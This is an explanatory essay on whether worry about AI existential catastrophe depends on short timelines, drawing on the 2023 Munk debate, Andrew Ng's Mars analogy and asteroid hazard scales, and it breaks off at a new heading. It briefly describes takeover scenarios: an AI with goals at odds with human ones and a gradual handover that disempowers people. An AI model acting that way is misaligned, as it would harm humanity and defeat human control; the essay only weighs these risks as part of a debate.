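# Does Concern About AI Catastrophe Depend on Short Timelines?

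## The dispute over dates, and the questions it mixes

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or another disaster from which humanity never recovers. The computer scientist Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. The idea reached a wide public only in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, when prominent researchers and the heads of several AI companies signed a statement naming extinction as a risk. Much of the argument since then has been about dates. Some people think worrying about an AI catastrophe is reasonable only if dangerous AI is roughly 5 to 20 years away. Others reply that AI could still threaten everyone even if the danger is distant.

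Four scientists argued the two positions in Toronto on 22 June 2023, in a public debate held by the Canadian series Munk Debates. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who works on AI, spoke for it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against it. Bengio and LeCun have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on the neural networks behind current AI.

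Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience voted for the motion and 33 percent against, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end of the evening, so the organisers emailed ballots to ticket holders. Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, first gave the second vote as 61 to 39; a reader later added the organisers' updated tally of 64 to 36. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this as a three-point swing and a win for the sceptics. This is weak evidence that the debate persuaded anyone, because von Wendt did not know how many people had returned the ballot, and such a small shift could easily come from differences in who replied. In a notice six days after the debate, Munk Debates (2023) said that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but a net swing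 does not show how many people did, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

The four debaters had different dates in mind. The Hub, a Canadian news outlet, published interviews that the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, had recorded with each of them before the debate. Tegmark called the matter "very imminent" and pointed to people who expected superhuman intelligence within two years. Bengio said he did not know whether it would take a few years or decades. On stage, according to von Wendt, he gave 5 to 20 years. LeCun also thought human-level AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years, but not through large language models, the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT, which he bet would disappear within five years. Mitchell gave no date. She did not expect dangerous AI in the foreseeable future, and she told Griffiths she had no way to answer about AI 500 years from now.

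So Bengio and LeCun roughly agreed about the date but voted opposite ways. LeCun's reasons for calm had little to do with timing. He argued that engineers would build AI step by step and keep it subservient, that they would not build it at all if they could not make it safe, and that well-meaning people would have more powerful AI than criminals. Those claims, if right, would hold whether the AI was built in 2030 or 2130. Only Mitchell based a large part of her case on how far off the AI was.

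A few days later, Steven Byrnes (2023) pointed out in *Munk AI debate* that the motion contained no date and mentioned no particular kind of AI, yet all four speakers and the moderator had argued about timelines and language models. He added that anyone would call a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123 an "existential threat". Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who sides firmly with Bengio and Tegmark, was most annoyed with his own side. He thought Bengio had come "awfully close to conceding" that timelines under 20 years are a precondition for concern about AI, though he was not sure that Bengio actually believed this.

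The interview with The Hub suggests that Bengio's concern did not depend on short timelines. He told Griffiths that he would worry even if superhuman AI were 20 years off, and that work should start "whether it's three years or 30 years", because societies respond slowly, citing climate change as an example. His argument is about how long a defence takes to build, so it would apply equally to a threat 40 years away if the defence needed 40 years. Byrnes may have got a different impression because Bengio had only recently become alarmed and attributed his alarm to recent progress in AI. A listener could easily infer that without that progress there would be nothing to worry about.

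At least one speaker separated the danger of AI from its arrival date. According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording, someone on the pro side (apparently Tegmark) argued that superhuman AI would disempower people whether it came in 5, 20 or 300 years. But according to the same summary, a speaker restated the subject as a risk to civilisation "in the foreseeable future", a phrase that is not in the motion.

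In fairness to the sceptics, "poses" is in the present tense, and in ordinary speech something that poses a threat is usually close. An earlier motion in the same series made the timing explicit. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021) gives the wording that the computer scientist Stuart Russell defended against Mitchell that year: the quest for true AI is "one of the great existential risks of our time". A good argument that dangerous AI is centuries away would directly rebut that motion, but it rebuts the 2023 motion only if the audience takes "poses" to mean that the threat is near.

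### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means an AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as human experts. Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field. Definitions of AGI vary a good deal, and the debaters moved freely between "AGI", "human-level" and "superhuman" AI, so the dates above do not all refer to the same event. LeCun and Bengio both gave 5 to 20 years, but LeCun was referring to human-level AI and Bengio to superhuman AI.

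A timeline is a person's forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive. It is most accurately stated as a probability distribution, such as a 10 percent chance within five years and a 50 percent chance within thirty. A single year is shorthand for something like the middle of that distribution. A timeline doesn't cover what happens after arrival, so two people can have the same timeline and disagree completely about what follows, as Bengio and LeCun nearly did.

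Existential risk has two standard definitions, both by philosophers. Nick Bostrom defines it as a risk that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. Video Highlight reports that Griffiths put this definition to the debaters during the evening. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines it as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Neither definition contains a date. Bostrom's word "premature" comes closest, but it is relative to how long humanity could otherwise have lasted, not to the present. Extinction in 2400 would be very premature if humanity might have lasted another million years.

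The definitions require a catastrophe to be large and permanent. They exclude one that kills one percent of humanity next year if the rest recover, but include one that permanently ends civilisation three centuries from now. Anyone who wants to reserve the phrase for near threats is therefore proposing a different definition, which is allowed but should be stated explicitly.

### Four questions

In Toronto, the term "existential threat" covered several distinct disagreements. It helps to separate them because only some depend on dates.

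One question is whether advanced AI could cause extinction or permanent ruin. The debaters' main arguments on this question did not involve dates. Tegmark described an AI with goals at odds with human goals, an obedient AI in the hands of a murderer, and a slow handover of decisions to machines that outcompete people. LeCun answered that machines would have no drive to dominate, because that drive comes from human evolution as a social species. Byrnes illustrates a trap in this debate with a fire department. An outside observer can say that fires are no great threat to a modern city because they rarely spread, but the fire chief, whose work is the reason they rarely spread, has to think of them as a very serious threat. LeCun spoke somewhat like the observer, saying there was no threat because engineers would solve it, while his opponents spoke like the chief, saying people must admit the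 threat so that engineers will solve it. Part of their disagreement was therefore about whether a statement of the risk should already assume that future work.

How probable a catastrophe is by a given date is a separate question, and estimates that leave out the date are hard to compare. Von Wendt, who admits to being heavily biased towards the pro side, noted that Tegmark put the risk above 10 percent, while LeCun put it on a level with death by asteroid, which Tegmark quantified as one in 100 million. Von Wendt reports no period for any of these figures, and a risk per year can be far smaller than a risk over all future time. Byrnes estimates a more than 10 percent chance that AI causes human extinction within the next 50 years, and because he states a period, a reader can see what would make the estimate false.

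People can also confuse the probability that superhuman AI arrives with the probability that it does harm. In his table of the debaters' positions, von Wendt first listed 10 to 50 percent as Bengio's estimate of existential risk. A commenter, evidently Bengio himself, corrected him, saying that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom had little or no exposure to AI safety. Someone could accept a 50 percent chance of superhuman AI and still think a catastrophe very unlikely.

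Another question is whether a disaster in 2150 would be as bad as one in 2030 that killed the same number of people. This is an ethical question, and learning more about neural networks won't answer it. None of the four debaters raised it in the interviews.

The last question is what to do now. Byrnes complains that the debaters and the moderator kept shifting to policy, seemingly without noticing, and that people in public life treat "this is a big problem" as nearly equivalent to "the government should do something drastic about this". He thinks alcoholism is a big problem but does not want Prohibition back. Similarly, he thinks existential risk from AI is a very big problem, but in 2023 he was weakly against a proposed ban on training very large models. In the 2015 online discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI), a commenter summarised a talk by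 LeCun. By that account, LeCun granted some risk, saying that human-level AI was not near but that important issues would come up when it was, and he recommended that people meanwhile talk about them but not act.

A yes-or-no vote on a motion squeezes all of this into one number. A questionnaire need not. When Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed an audience at Harvard in March 2026, they asked about the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development goes on unimpeded, about people's confidence in their estimates, and about how high a global priority the problem should have. Those can come apart in the same person. (Soares was hardly a neutral party, since the event centred on a book that he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.)

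### The near-date argument

The best-known popular version of the case against early worry comes from Andrew Ng, who in 2015 was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. His interview is preserved in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, and a Robohub listing under the same title shows that it was out by 27 February 2015 (Siegel, 2015). Ng said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said that hundreds of years from now people may have colonised Mars, and overpopulation there may be a serious problem, with people dying of pollution, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he did not know.

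This is more careful than the version most people remember. Ng was explaining how he spent his own working time, and he allowed that the problem might one day be serious. As he repeated the line, it got shorter and its meaning shifted. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) gives the version he was using by March 2016: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." In a Quora answer, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, Ng applied the comparison to "evil superintelligence" and added that nobody had even landed on Mars yet. These later versions are about what to worry about rather than what to work on, and readers can easily take them to mean that there is no danger.

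Spelled out, the near-date argument has four premises, and most people who use it rely on one or two of them without saying which:

1. Nobody can say anything reliable about AI decades ahead.
2. Harm that comes later counts for less.
3. Nobody can do anything useful about the problem yet.
4. Present problems have the first claim on attention and money.

Therefore, concern about AI catastrophe is reasonable only if dangerous AI is about 5 to 20 years away.

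All the premises but the second are easy to find in the sources above. Ng's "I don't know" about hundreds or thousands of years is an example of premise 1, and so is Mitchell's answer about the year 2500 or so. LeCun stated premise 3 when he told The Hub that engineers have not yet invented the design for human-level AI, so demanding that it be safe is "like asking for turbojets to be safe in 1930". Mitchell pressed premise 4 in both her opening and closing statements, arguing that talk of extinction crowds out the problems of disinformation and bias. Ng had made a similar complaint in an article by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), where he says that hype about evil AI whitewashes the more serious issue of job displacement.

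The premises do not obviously imply the same cut-off. They concern how far ahead forecasts stay reliable, how steeply someone discounts the future, how long a defence takes to prepare and how bad today's problems are. These are largely unrelated, so it would be a coincidence if they all implied a cut-off of 20 years. Someone who proposes that figure should explain which premise it comes from.

The more important question is what the premises would establish if they were true. Suppose a person accepts the premise about later harm and counts a death in 2100 as half as bad as a death today. This changes how much weight the person gives to deaths in 2100, but not how many people would die or how probable their deaths are. At a steep enough discount rate, preventing the catastrophe may no longer be worth a sacrifice now, even though the catastrophe is just as likely as before.

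Similarly, being unable to do anything useful about a danger does not make it smaller. Physicians in the fourteenth century had no treatment for plague, but the disease was no less deadly. If LeCun is right that nobody can make a machine safe before it is invented, it makes sense to wait, perhaps while watching for when work becomes possible. It does not follow that the machine will be safe. LeCun believes it will be because he is confident in engineers and in his own proposed design, and those reasons have to be judged separately from the turbojet comparison.

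Ng's comparison depends on this premise and on some assumptions about Mars. Overpopulation there could only follow a landing, a settlement and generations of growth, all of which would be conspicuous. The trouble would build slowly, and the settlers would have time to respond after it became visible. The dispute is about when to start work. If dangerous AI comes with the same warnings and the same time to respond, waiting will do little harm and Ng's choice of work was a good one. If it could come quickly, or if the defence takes longer to prepare than the warning allows, the comparison doesn't justify waiting.

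The premise about present problems has drawn the most criticism. Byrnes makes three objections to Mitchell's use of it. First, by the same logic, climate change distracts from obesity, and obesity from some other problem. Second, the present and future problems overlap, since the difficulty of inspecting large trained models makes both worse. Third, the argument assumes the motion is false, because if AI really has more than a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within 50 years, it deserves attention even if other serious problems then get less. One of his readers objected that it is legitimate to demand that problems be ranked, because public money and attention are limited. The reader is right, and Byrnes agreed that priorities matter, though he doubted that Mitchell was really setting them. But ranking AI catastrophe below disinformation requires some estimate of how likely the catastrophe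 is, so this premise cannot replace an answer to the question of probability.

The near-date argument survives all this if "concern" means the worry, effort and money that people devote to a risk, rather than the belief that the risk exists. A person can accept that AI may one day destroy humanity, think that nothing useful can be done for 50 years, and consistently be unconcerned in this sense. Ng's original remark fits this reading well. The mistake is to treat a conclusion about effort as a finding about the risk, which is roughly what happens when people use premises 3 and 4 as reasons to vote against a motion like the one in Toronto.

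The remaining premise, the first, is the only one that bears directly on whether anyone should believe in the danger and how likely it is, but it is not enough for the argument. If nobody can say anything reliable about AI in 2080, then nobody can reliably say that it will be harmless. Concluding that the risk is negligible, rather than unknown, requires a further rule, such as that a risk deserves belief only when somebody has a tested quantitative model of it. Mitchell seemed to Byrnes to be asking for something like this. He replied by imagining astronomers who watch a fleet of alien ships draw nearer each year. They would have no validated model for estimating the chance that the aliens mean to wipe out humanity, but it would be foolish to call that chance "obviously negligible". The example shows that the rule is too strong as stated. It doesn't settle anything about AI, because the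 astronomers can already see the fleet, and the two sides dispute whether anything comparable can be seen in the case of AI.

Judgments about how far off advanced AI is have also aged badly. When Splinter asked Ng about AI in 40 years, he gave no date but said that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. His evidence was that machines translating between English and Chinese had processed far more parallel text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet still translated far worse than people. Eight years later Tegmark, arguing the other side, told The Hub that GPT-4's ability to translate English into Chinese was one sign of how far AI had come. Byrnes, who counts the next 30 years as foreseeable, concludes only that nobody should be 99 percent sure that a given level of AI is more than 30 years away, or 99 percent sure that it is less.

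This uncertainty is a problem for the near-date argument even if one accepts all its premises and worries only about dangerous AI that arrives within 20 years. Someone who thinks AGI will most likely take 60 years may well leave a 5 or 10 percent chance that it takes fewer than 20. A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that a chance of that size is enough to show that AI safety is fairly urgent, while dismissing it as distant requires arguing that the chance is practically zero. Another commenter worried that demands for near-certainty lead to Pascal's mugging, in which any tiny probability of a huge loss dictates what one does. That worry is reasonable when the chance is one in a billion but has much less force at one in twenty, though this is only the chance that AGI arrives within 20 years, not that it causes a catastrophe.

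## Asteroids with distant impact dates

Stuart Russell answered Ng's remark about Mars in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an October 2019 article. He wrote that if astronomers detected a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, people would start a worldwide emergency project immediately rather than wait until 2068, because nobody can say beforehand how long a solution will take.

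Like Byrnes's meteor of 2123, the example relies on a belief about asteroids that nearly everyone accepts. People who worry about AI have used several such examples, and they do not all support the same conclusion.

### What the examples are for

Russell's asteroid example is about when to start preparing for a danger. The latest safe starting date is the date of the danger minus the lead time, which is the time it takes to prepare a defence and put it in place. If the asteroid is due in 2069, work can wait until 2059 if deflection takes 10 years, but had to start in 2019, when Russell was writing, if it takes 50. Russell concluded that people should start at once because they don't know the lead time. His conclusion depends on that uncertainty, since engineers who had deflected many asteroids and knew that the job took eight years could reasonably wait until the 2050s. The example also can't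 show that AI is dangerous, because Russell stipulates that the asteroid will hit.

In December 2025 *MIT Technology Review* published a newer version of the analogy from Russell, with the collision in 2067. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who did the interviews, gives the background in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many people that August, and two officials in the Trump administration treated the people worried about AI as refuted. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the notion of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". Russell told Lovely that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". His analogy shows that "not dangerous" doesn't follow from "not soon", since an asteroid predicted to hit in 2067 instead of 2030 is still predicted to hit.

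Byrnes claimed much less for his meteor. When a reader asked whether he thought the risk from AI was equivalent to a giant meteor, he replied in the comments on *Munk AI debate* that he was only making a narrow point, that "existential threat" does not generally imply "imminent". He doesn't think the two dangers are similar in size. He cited an estimate from Ord's *The Precipice* that natural asteroids and comets have about a one in a million chance of causing human extinction in the next century. For AI, he said, he would put the chance above 50 percent in the next 30 years if someone forced him to pick a number. (One in a million per century is one in 100 million per year, so the asteroid figure that Tegmark gave in Toronto may have been an annual one.)

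Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) uses aliens instead of an asteroid. As Time retells the story, an alien civilisation emails humanity: "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years." Humanity's automatic reply says that it is out of the office and will respond on its return. The joke is that humanity neglects the warning. In some ways the aliens resemble AI more closely than an asteroid does, because they give a range of dates, they are more capable than people, and nobody knows what they will do on arrival. But this also makes the story a weaker argument, because someone who expects friendly aliens, or thinks no preparation could make any difference, has a reason to carry on as before. With an asteroid, everyone can name the harm and roughly imagine a defence.

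Tegmark's April 2023 essay in *Time*, *The ‘Don’t Look Up’ Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, gives no impact date. Tegmark asks readers to imagine that half of all astronomers give a large inbound asteroid at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. He makes a good case that a 10 percent chance is enough to act on when half the experts support that estimate. The analogy doesn't help with distant threats, because "inbound" suggests that the asteroid is already close.

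### How astronomers rate a distant impact

All these examples depend on a guess about how people would treat an asteroid with a distant impact date. Astronomers have had to decide this in practice, because their surveys regularly find objects with a small chance of hitting the Earth decades from now. They rate these objects on two scales, which account for the impact date in different ways.

The International Astronomical Union adopted the Torino scale in 1999 to inform the public about possible impacts. Astronomers rate each possible impact from 0 to 10, in whole numbers, according to how likely it is and how much damage it would do. The rating does not depend on how soon the impact would happen, according to NASA's guide to the scale. In *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts* (2002), Chesley, Chodas and colleagues regarded this as a drawback for specialists, since an impact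 90 days away scores the same as a similar one 90 years away.

A collision rates 10 on the Torino scale if it is certain and may threaten the future of civilisation. If Russell's asteroid was big enough, it would have rated 10 in 2019 and would still rate 10 in 2068. This fits Byrnes's point about words, though his meteor only just qualified for a rating in 2023, because the scale officially covers only the next 100 years.

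NASA's advice for each level does depend on the date. At levels 3 and 4, where the chance of local or regional destruction is at least 1 percent, the public and its officials should pay attention if the encounter is less than a decade away. At level 5, a serious but uncertain threat of regional devastation, governments may need contingency plans if the encounter is less than a decade away. At level 6, where a large object could cause a global catastrophe, that limit rises to three decades. At level 7, a very close encounter with such an object at any time in the next century, international planning is warranted.

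This gives the near-date argument some support, because experts in a mature science tell the public that some possible disasters deserve its attention only if they are less than ten years away. But the ten-year limit applies to local and regional damage. For a global catastrophe the limits are 30 years and a century, so the Torino scale doesn't support a 20-year limit for anyone who regards AI as a possible global catastrophe. The limits are also meant for the public and governments, whereas NASA wants astronomers to pay attention at levels 3 to 5 whatever the date.

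Even a decade's warning can leave little time for a defence if nobody will pay for one before the evidence is in. *How we track near Earth asteroids* (Hyman, 2025) reports that early in 2025 experts gave 2024 YR4, an asteroid about the size of a superyacht, as much as a 1 in 33 chance of hitting the Earth in eight years. It was about to pass out of view until 2028, so astronomers might have had to wait until then to learn whether it would hit, leaving only about four years to act. Later observations ruled the collision out.

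Specialists use the Palermo scale, which Chesley and colleagues proposed for sorting large numbers of unlikely impacts. *The Palermo Technical Impact Hazard Scale* gives the formula:

PS = log10( PI / (fB × DT) )

PI is the probability of the impact and DT is the number of years until it would happen. The background frequency, fB, is the chance per year that any asteroid or comet hits the Earth with at least as much energy. Chesley and colleagues approximate it as 0.03 × E^(−4/5), where E is the energy in megatons of TNT. By that formula, the chance of an impact of at least one megaton in any given year is 3 percent, and the chance of one of at least 100,000 megatons is about 3 in a million.

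The scale is logarithmic, so each whole point is a factor of ten. A rating of 0 means the predicted impact is as likely as a random impact of at least that size between now and the predicted date. At −2 it is a hundredth as likely, and at +2 it is a hundred times as likely.

Dividing by the years remaining changes what astronomers compare a predicted impact with, but not the impact's probability or energy, so it doesn't discount distant harm. A longer wait gives other asteroids more chances to hit first, so a danger that stands out against the background risk of the next 50 years may be nearly lost in the background risk of the next thousand. Chesley and colleagues also measure the danger itself by its expected energy, which is the probability of the impact multiplied by its energy. They don't reduce this figure for distant impacts, as they would have to if they discounted later harm.

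### The asteroid 1950 DA

Asteroid 1950 DA is a little over a kilometre across. Astronomers observed it for 17 days in 1950, then lost it until the last night of 2000. Radar measurements in March 2001 showed that it might hit the Earth on 16 March 2880. NASA put the chance at no more than 1 in 300, which gave a Palermo rating of +0.17. It was then the only known asteroid that might pose a greater danger than the background risk of impacts.

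That rating implies a background frequency of about 2.6 in a million per year for impacts of this size, which adds up to a chance of roughly 1 in 440 over 878 years. A chance of 1 in 300 is about one and a half times as large, and the base-10 logarithm of that ratio is 0.17. The table shows how the rating would change if the asteroid had the same chance of hitting sooner.

| Years until the possible impact | Chance that it hits | Background chance over those years | Ratio | Palermo rating |
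|---|---|---|---|---|
| 878 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 440 | 1.5 | +0.17 |
| 100 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 3,900 | 13 | +1.1 |
| 50 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 7,800 | 26 | +1.4 |
| 10 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 39,000 | 130 | +2.1 |

The rows differ only in the comparison. Each has the same chance that the asteroid hits and the same impact energy, about 120,000 megatons by the formula.

Still, Chesley and colleagues designed the scale partly to guide how much observing and computing each object gets, and they consider it a merit that the scale reflects urgency. So asteroid specialists, like Ng in his original remark, treat a distant date as a legitimate reason to spend less effort now.

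They come closest to the near-date argument in an example about 433 Eros, a far larger asteroid. By their rough estimate, Eros has a one in a million chance of hitting the Earth about a million years from now. Its expected energy is 160 megatons, while the highest total for any of the 23 asteroids in their main tables is about 6. But its Palermo rating is only −3.9, and they conclude that the collision is a worry "for future Earthlings, but not for us". Their conclusion doesn't depend on future Earthlings mattering less. People alive today can safely leave the problem to their descendants, because any defence anyone can imagine would take far less than a million years. It would be reckless to say the same about a collision in 2069.

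The estimated odds that asteroid 1950 DA will hit Earth in 2880 have changed considerably since 2001. Farnocchia and Chesley (2013), in *Assessment of the 2880 impact threat from asteroid (29075) 1950 DA*, put them at about 4 in 10,000, with a Palermo rating of −0.58, still the highest for any known possible impact. *Impact threat analysis update completed for 1950 DA*, from the European Space Agency (ESA), gives the 2015 estimate as about 1 in 8,000. Using all the measurements up to December 2021, ESA put the odds at about 1 in 50,000 and the rating at about −2. New measurements could raise the odds again.

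Few people would worry much about a 1 in 50,000 chance of impact. NASA's earlier position is more relevant to the argument about AI, because it said there was "no reason for concern" when the upper limit was still 1 in 300. It explained that the true chance might be close to zero, depending on which way the asteroid spins, and that a miss was the most likely result. It also said that there were 878 years, or 35 generations, to learn more, and that with centuries of warning, people could move the asteroid if necessary by a method as simple as dusting its surface with chalk or charcoal.

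None of this implies that deaths in 2880 count for less. NASA openly described how bad an impact could be, citing a simulation in which a similar object hits the North Atlantic and 400-foot waves reach the beaches from Cape Cod to Cape Hatteras two hours later. In 2003 the President of India, A.P.J. Abdul Kalam, called for an effort to deflect or destroy 1950 DA. NASA was content to keep measuring, and the odds have so far supported that decision.

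NASA's calm therefore depended on a low probability of impact and on having far more time than a known defence would need. Someone who wants to be equally calm about AI in 2100 has to argue for both. A distant date doesn't show that a catastrophe is unlikely, and it doesn't show that there is enough time unless we have some idea of how long the defence takes.

### Why an early push can be small

To deflect an asteroid, engineers would usually speed it up or slow it down slightly along its orbit, so that the Earth is not there when it reaches the point where their orbits cross. The Earth moves its own width in about seven minutes, so the asteroid only has to arrive a few minutes early or late. A change in speed alters how long each orbit takes, and the difference grows with every orbit. As a rule of thumb, the asteroid is displaced by three times the change in speed multiplied by the time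 since the push.

Shifting the asteroid by the Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres, would take a change in speed of very roughly 7 centimetres per second one year ahead, 7 millimetres per second ten years ahead, and 0.7 millimetres per second a century ahead. Thomas Ahrens and Alan Harris made an estimate of this kind in *Nature* in 1992, and got about one centimetre per second for a decade's warning. These speeds are tiny, but 1950 DA weighs at least two billion tonnes, so a tenfold difference in the required push can easily determine whether the job is feasible.

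Over centuries the advantage can be much larger than the rule suggests. Sunlight warms an asteroid, and the heat it gives off as it rotates pushes it very weakly, which astronomers call the Yarkovsky effect. Farnocchia and Chesley calculated where 1950 DA would be in 2880 with and without pushes of about this strength. By simple arithmetic, one of these pushes would change the asteroid's speed by less than two millimetres per second in total over more than 860 years. But it shifted the position in 2880 by 6.4 million kilometres, a thousand times the Earth's radius, because close passes by planets along the way magnify small differences.

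This is why NASA could suggest chalk dust, which would change how much light the asteroid's surface reflects so that sunlight would provide the push. A long lead time reduces the size of the push needed, and it can also make cheap, gentle methods possible that would be useless with five years to go. NASA notes, however, that such a method could need anywhere from years to centuries of warning, depending on which planets the asteroid passes.

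The period when an asteroid is easy to deflect can also end suddenly, long before the impact. In the mid-2000s astronomers could not rule out that the asteroid Apophis would hit the Earth some years after a close pass in 2029. The Space Review explained that the danger depended on whether Apophis went through a "keyhole" 640 metres across during that pass. Before 2029, a spacecraft would only have had to shift Apophis by a few hundred metres to make it miss the keyhole. Afterwards, making it miss the Earth would have meant shifting it by thousands of kilometres, about 20,000 times as far. (Astronomers have since ruled out an impact by Apophis for at least a century.) Anyone who had used only the impact date to decide when to start would have missed the chance to deflect it easily.

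All of this supports Russell, but 1950 DA also shows a drawback of early action that his example leaves out. The effect that magnifies a small push also magnifies small measurement errors. In Farnocchia and Chesley's calculation, the uncertainty in the asteroid's position in 2880 was about 1.65 million kilometres, roughly a hundred times the width of the stretch in which it would hit the Earth. Even the right direction for a push was unclear. The analysis published in 2002 found that an impact was more likely if the asteroid spun in the same direction as it orbits the Sun. With better data, Farnocchia and Chesley found the opposite. Sunlight pushes an asteroid one way or the other depending on the direction of its spin, so a team that had set out in 2002 to steer 1950 DA away from the Earth might, by the later calculation, have steered it closer.

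Measurement was the early work that clearly helped, and it could do no harm if the first analysis was wrong. Farnocchia and Chesley knew that the next good opportunity would come in 2032, when the asteroid will be close enough for radar again. A sceptic about early action on AI can fairly use this case as a reason to avoid irreversible steps while the danger is poorly understood. But it doesn't justify doing nothing, because without further observations the estimate of the asteroid's impact odds would still be "at most 1 in 300".

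### Where AI differs from an asteroid

The asteroid examples help clarify what "existential" means and when to start work, but they are much less useful for deciding how worried to be about AI.

One problem with Russell's and Byrnes's analogies is that their asteroids are certain to hit. The asteroid's arrival corresponds to the arrival of AGI or superintelligence, and the Toronto debaters disagreed mostly about whether a catastrophe would follow. Someone like LeCun can accept everything Russell says about 2069 and still argue that AGI won't be catastrophic. An asteroid with stated odds of impact, such as 1950 DA, is a fairer comparison because it leaves open whether a catastrophe will happen.

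The two cases also differ in what is uncertain. Astronomers know the day on which 1950 DA might hit, but not whether it will. Even people who are sure that dangerous AI will arrive disagree by decades about when. This difference doesn't favour the sceptics, because an hour's delay would make an asteroid miss the Earth, while a 30-year delay would only postpone the arrival of dangerous AI.

Open Philanthropy's *Asteroid detection* describes the risk of asteroid impacts as quite well understood compared with other long-term risks such as climate change and nuclear war. Astronomers can use known physics to calculate an orbit centuries ahead, and they can list what the calculation leaves out. For 1950 DA, NASA lists factors ranging from the pressure of sunlight to the tides of the galaxy and estimates how much each one matters. Nobody has a comparable list for AI.

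Engineers can also work out from an asteroid's mass and orbit what it would take to deflect it, but LeCun, comparing AI to turbojets in 1930, objected that nobody yet has the design that would need to be made safe. The time needed to make AI safe is therefore unknown, which is the condition under which Russell's argument applies. It is also unclear whether work done now would shorten it. Russell told Time, without giving a date, that what counts is whether general-purpose AI arrives before people work out how to make it safe, and he thought it now much more likely that the AI would come first.

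A reader of *Munk AI debate* objected to the meteor comparison on different grounds. People would accept a meteor as an existential threat, the reader wrote, if several independent bodies, such as NASA, ESA and the Russian and Chinese space agencies, announced a decent probability of impact, perhaps 5 or 10 percent, and published their calculations. For AI timelines, there are no groups that have comparable credibility at stake and are certain to be independent of each other. This is a good point. ESA revised the odds for 1950 DA in agreement with two other monitoring systems, one at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the Italian-based NEODyS, so a person who knows no astronomy can reasonably trust the figure.

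Someone replied that the threat would not depend on the calculations. They argued that people would still treat the asteroid as an existential threat even if astronomers couldn't work out the odds until five years before the impact date, and until then could say only that they couldn't rule out an impact. The first reader answered that nothing could stop all the world's astronomers from calculating the odds, and asked why such an unlikely restriction was relevant.

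The case of an asteroid whose impact odds cannot be calculated is very relevant to AI, because we are in roughly the same position there. But a bare possibility moves people less than this comparison implies. At the start of 2002, Chesley and colleagues counted nine lost asteroids that might still hit the Earth, and they considered only one of them a noteworthy hazard. They could be relaxed because the odds they had were tiny. People who are worried about AI therefore have to give some reason to think that the chance of catastrophe is more than tiny, beyond the fact that nobody can rule it out. As with Byrnes's alien fleet, that reason need not come from a tested model.

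The most important difference between AI and an asteroid is that people are building AI. Russell made this point in his answer to Ng. He wrote that worrying about overpopulation on Mars sounds absurd partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies and governments are putting enormous resources into AI. A closer comparison, he wrote, would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat when they arrived. The profile in Time makes the same correction to his alien story, remarking that he spent the first half of his career hastening the aliens' arrival.

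Optimists can argue that people control AI in a way they don't control asteroids. Engineers can test a machine, redesign it or decide not to build it, as LeCun expects them to do if they can't make it safe. On the other hand, a government that wanted to deflect an asteroid would have few opponents, because nobody would lose money and no country would fear falling behind a rival. People who want to slow AI down have to persuade those who are paying for it. Worrying about 1950 DA can't change when it crosses the Earth's orbit, but people partly decide when powerful AI arrives. Their worry may delay it, or may bring it closer by convincing more people of how powerful it will be.

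## How arrival dates enter the probability of catastrophe

The probability of an AI catastrophe depends on when dangerous AI (AI capable of causing an existential catastrophe) arrives and on whether it then causes one. It is hard to tell how much the arrival date matters without separating these two factors.

### The formula

Start with one year. Suppose a forecaster gives a 3 percent chance that dangerous AI first arrives in 2045, and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if it arrives then. The year 2045 adds 3 percent of 10 percent, or 0.3 percentage points, to the total risk. AI can arrive for the first time only once, so the forecaster can do the same for every other year and add up the results without counting anything twice. For a horizon of H years:

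Risk(H) = P(1) × C(1) + P(2) × C(2) + … + P(H) × C(H)

P(t) is the chance that dangerous AI first arrives t years from now. C(t), the conditional risk, is the chance of catastrophe given arrival in that year. A timeline gives the values of P but not those of C.

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, split the question similarly when it offered $225,000 for essays that might change its views. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), who announced the contest, asked for the probability of AGI by 2043 and, separately, for the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control, given AGI by 2070. They defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. The second answer also covers AGI that arrives between 2043 and 2070, so it should be multiplied by the probability of AGI by 2070, which they didn't ask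 for, rather than by the first answer.

### Two forecasters

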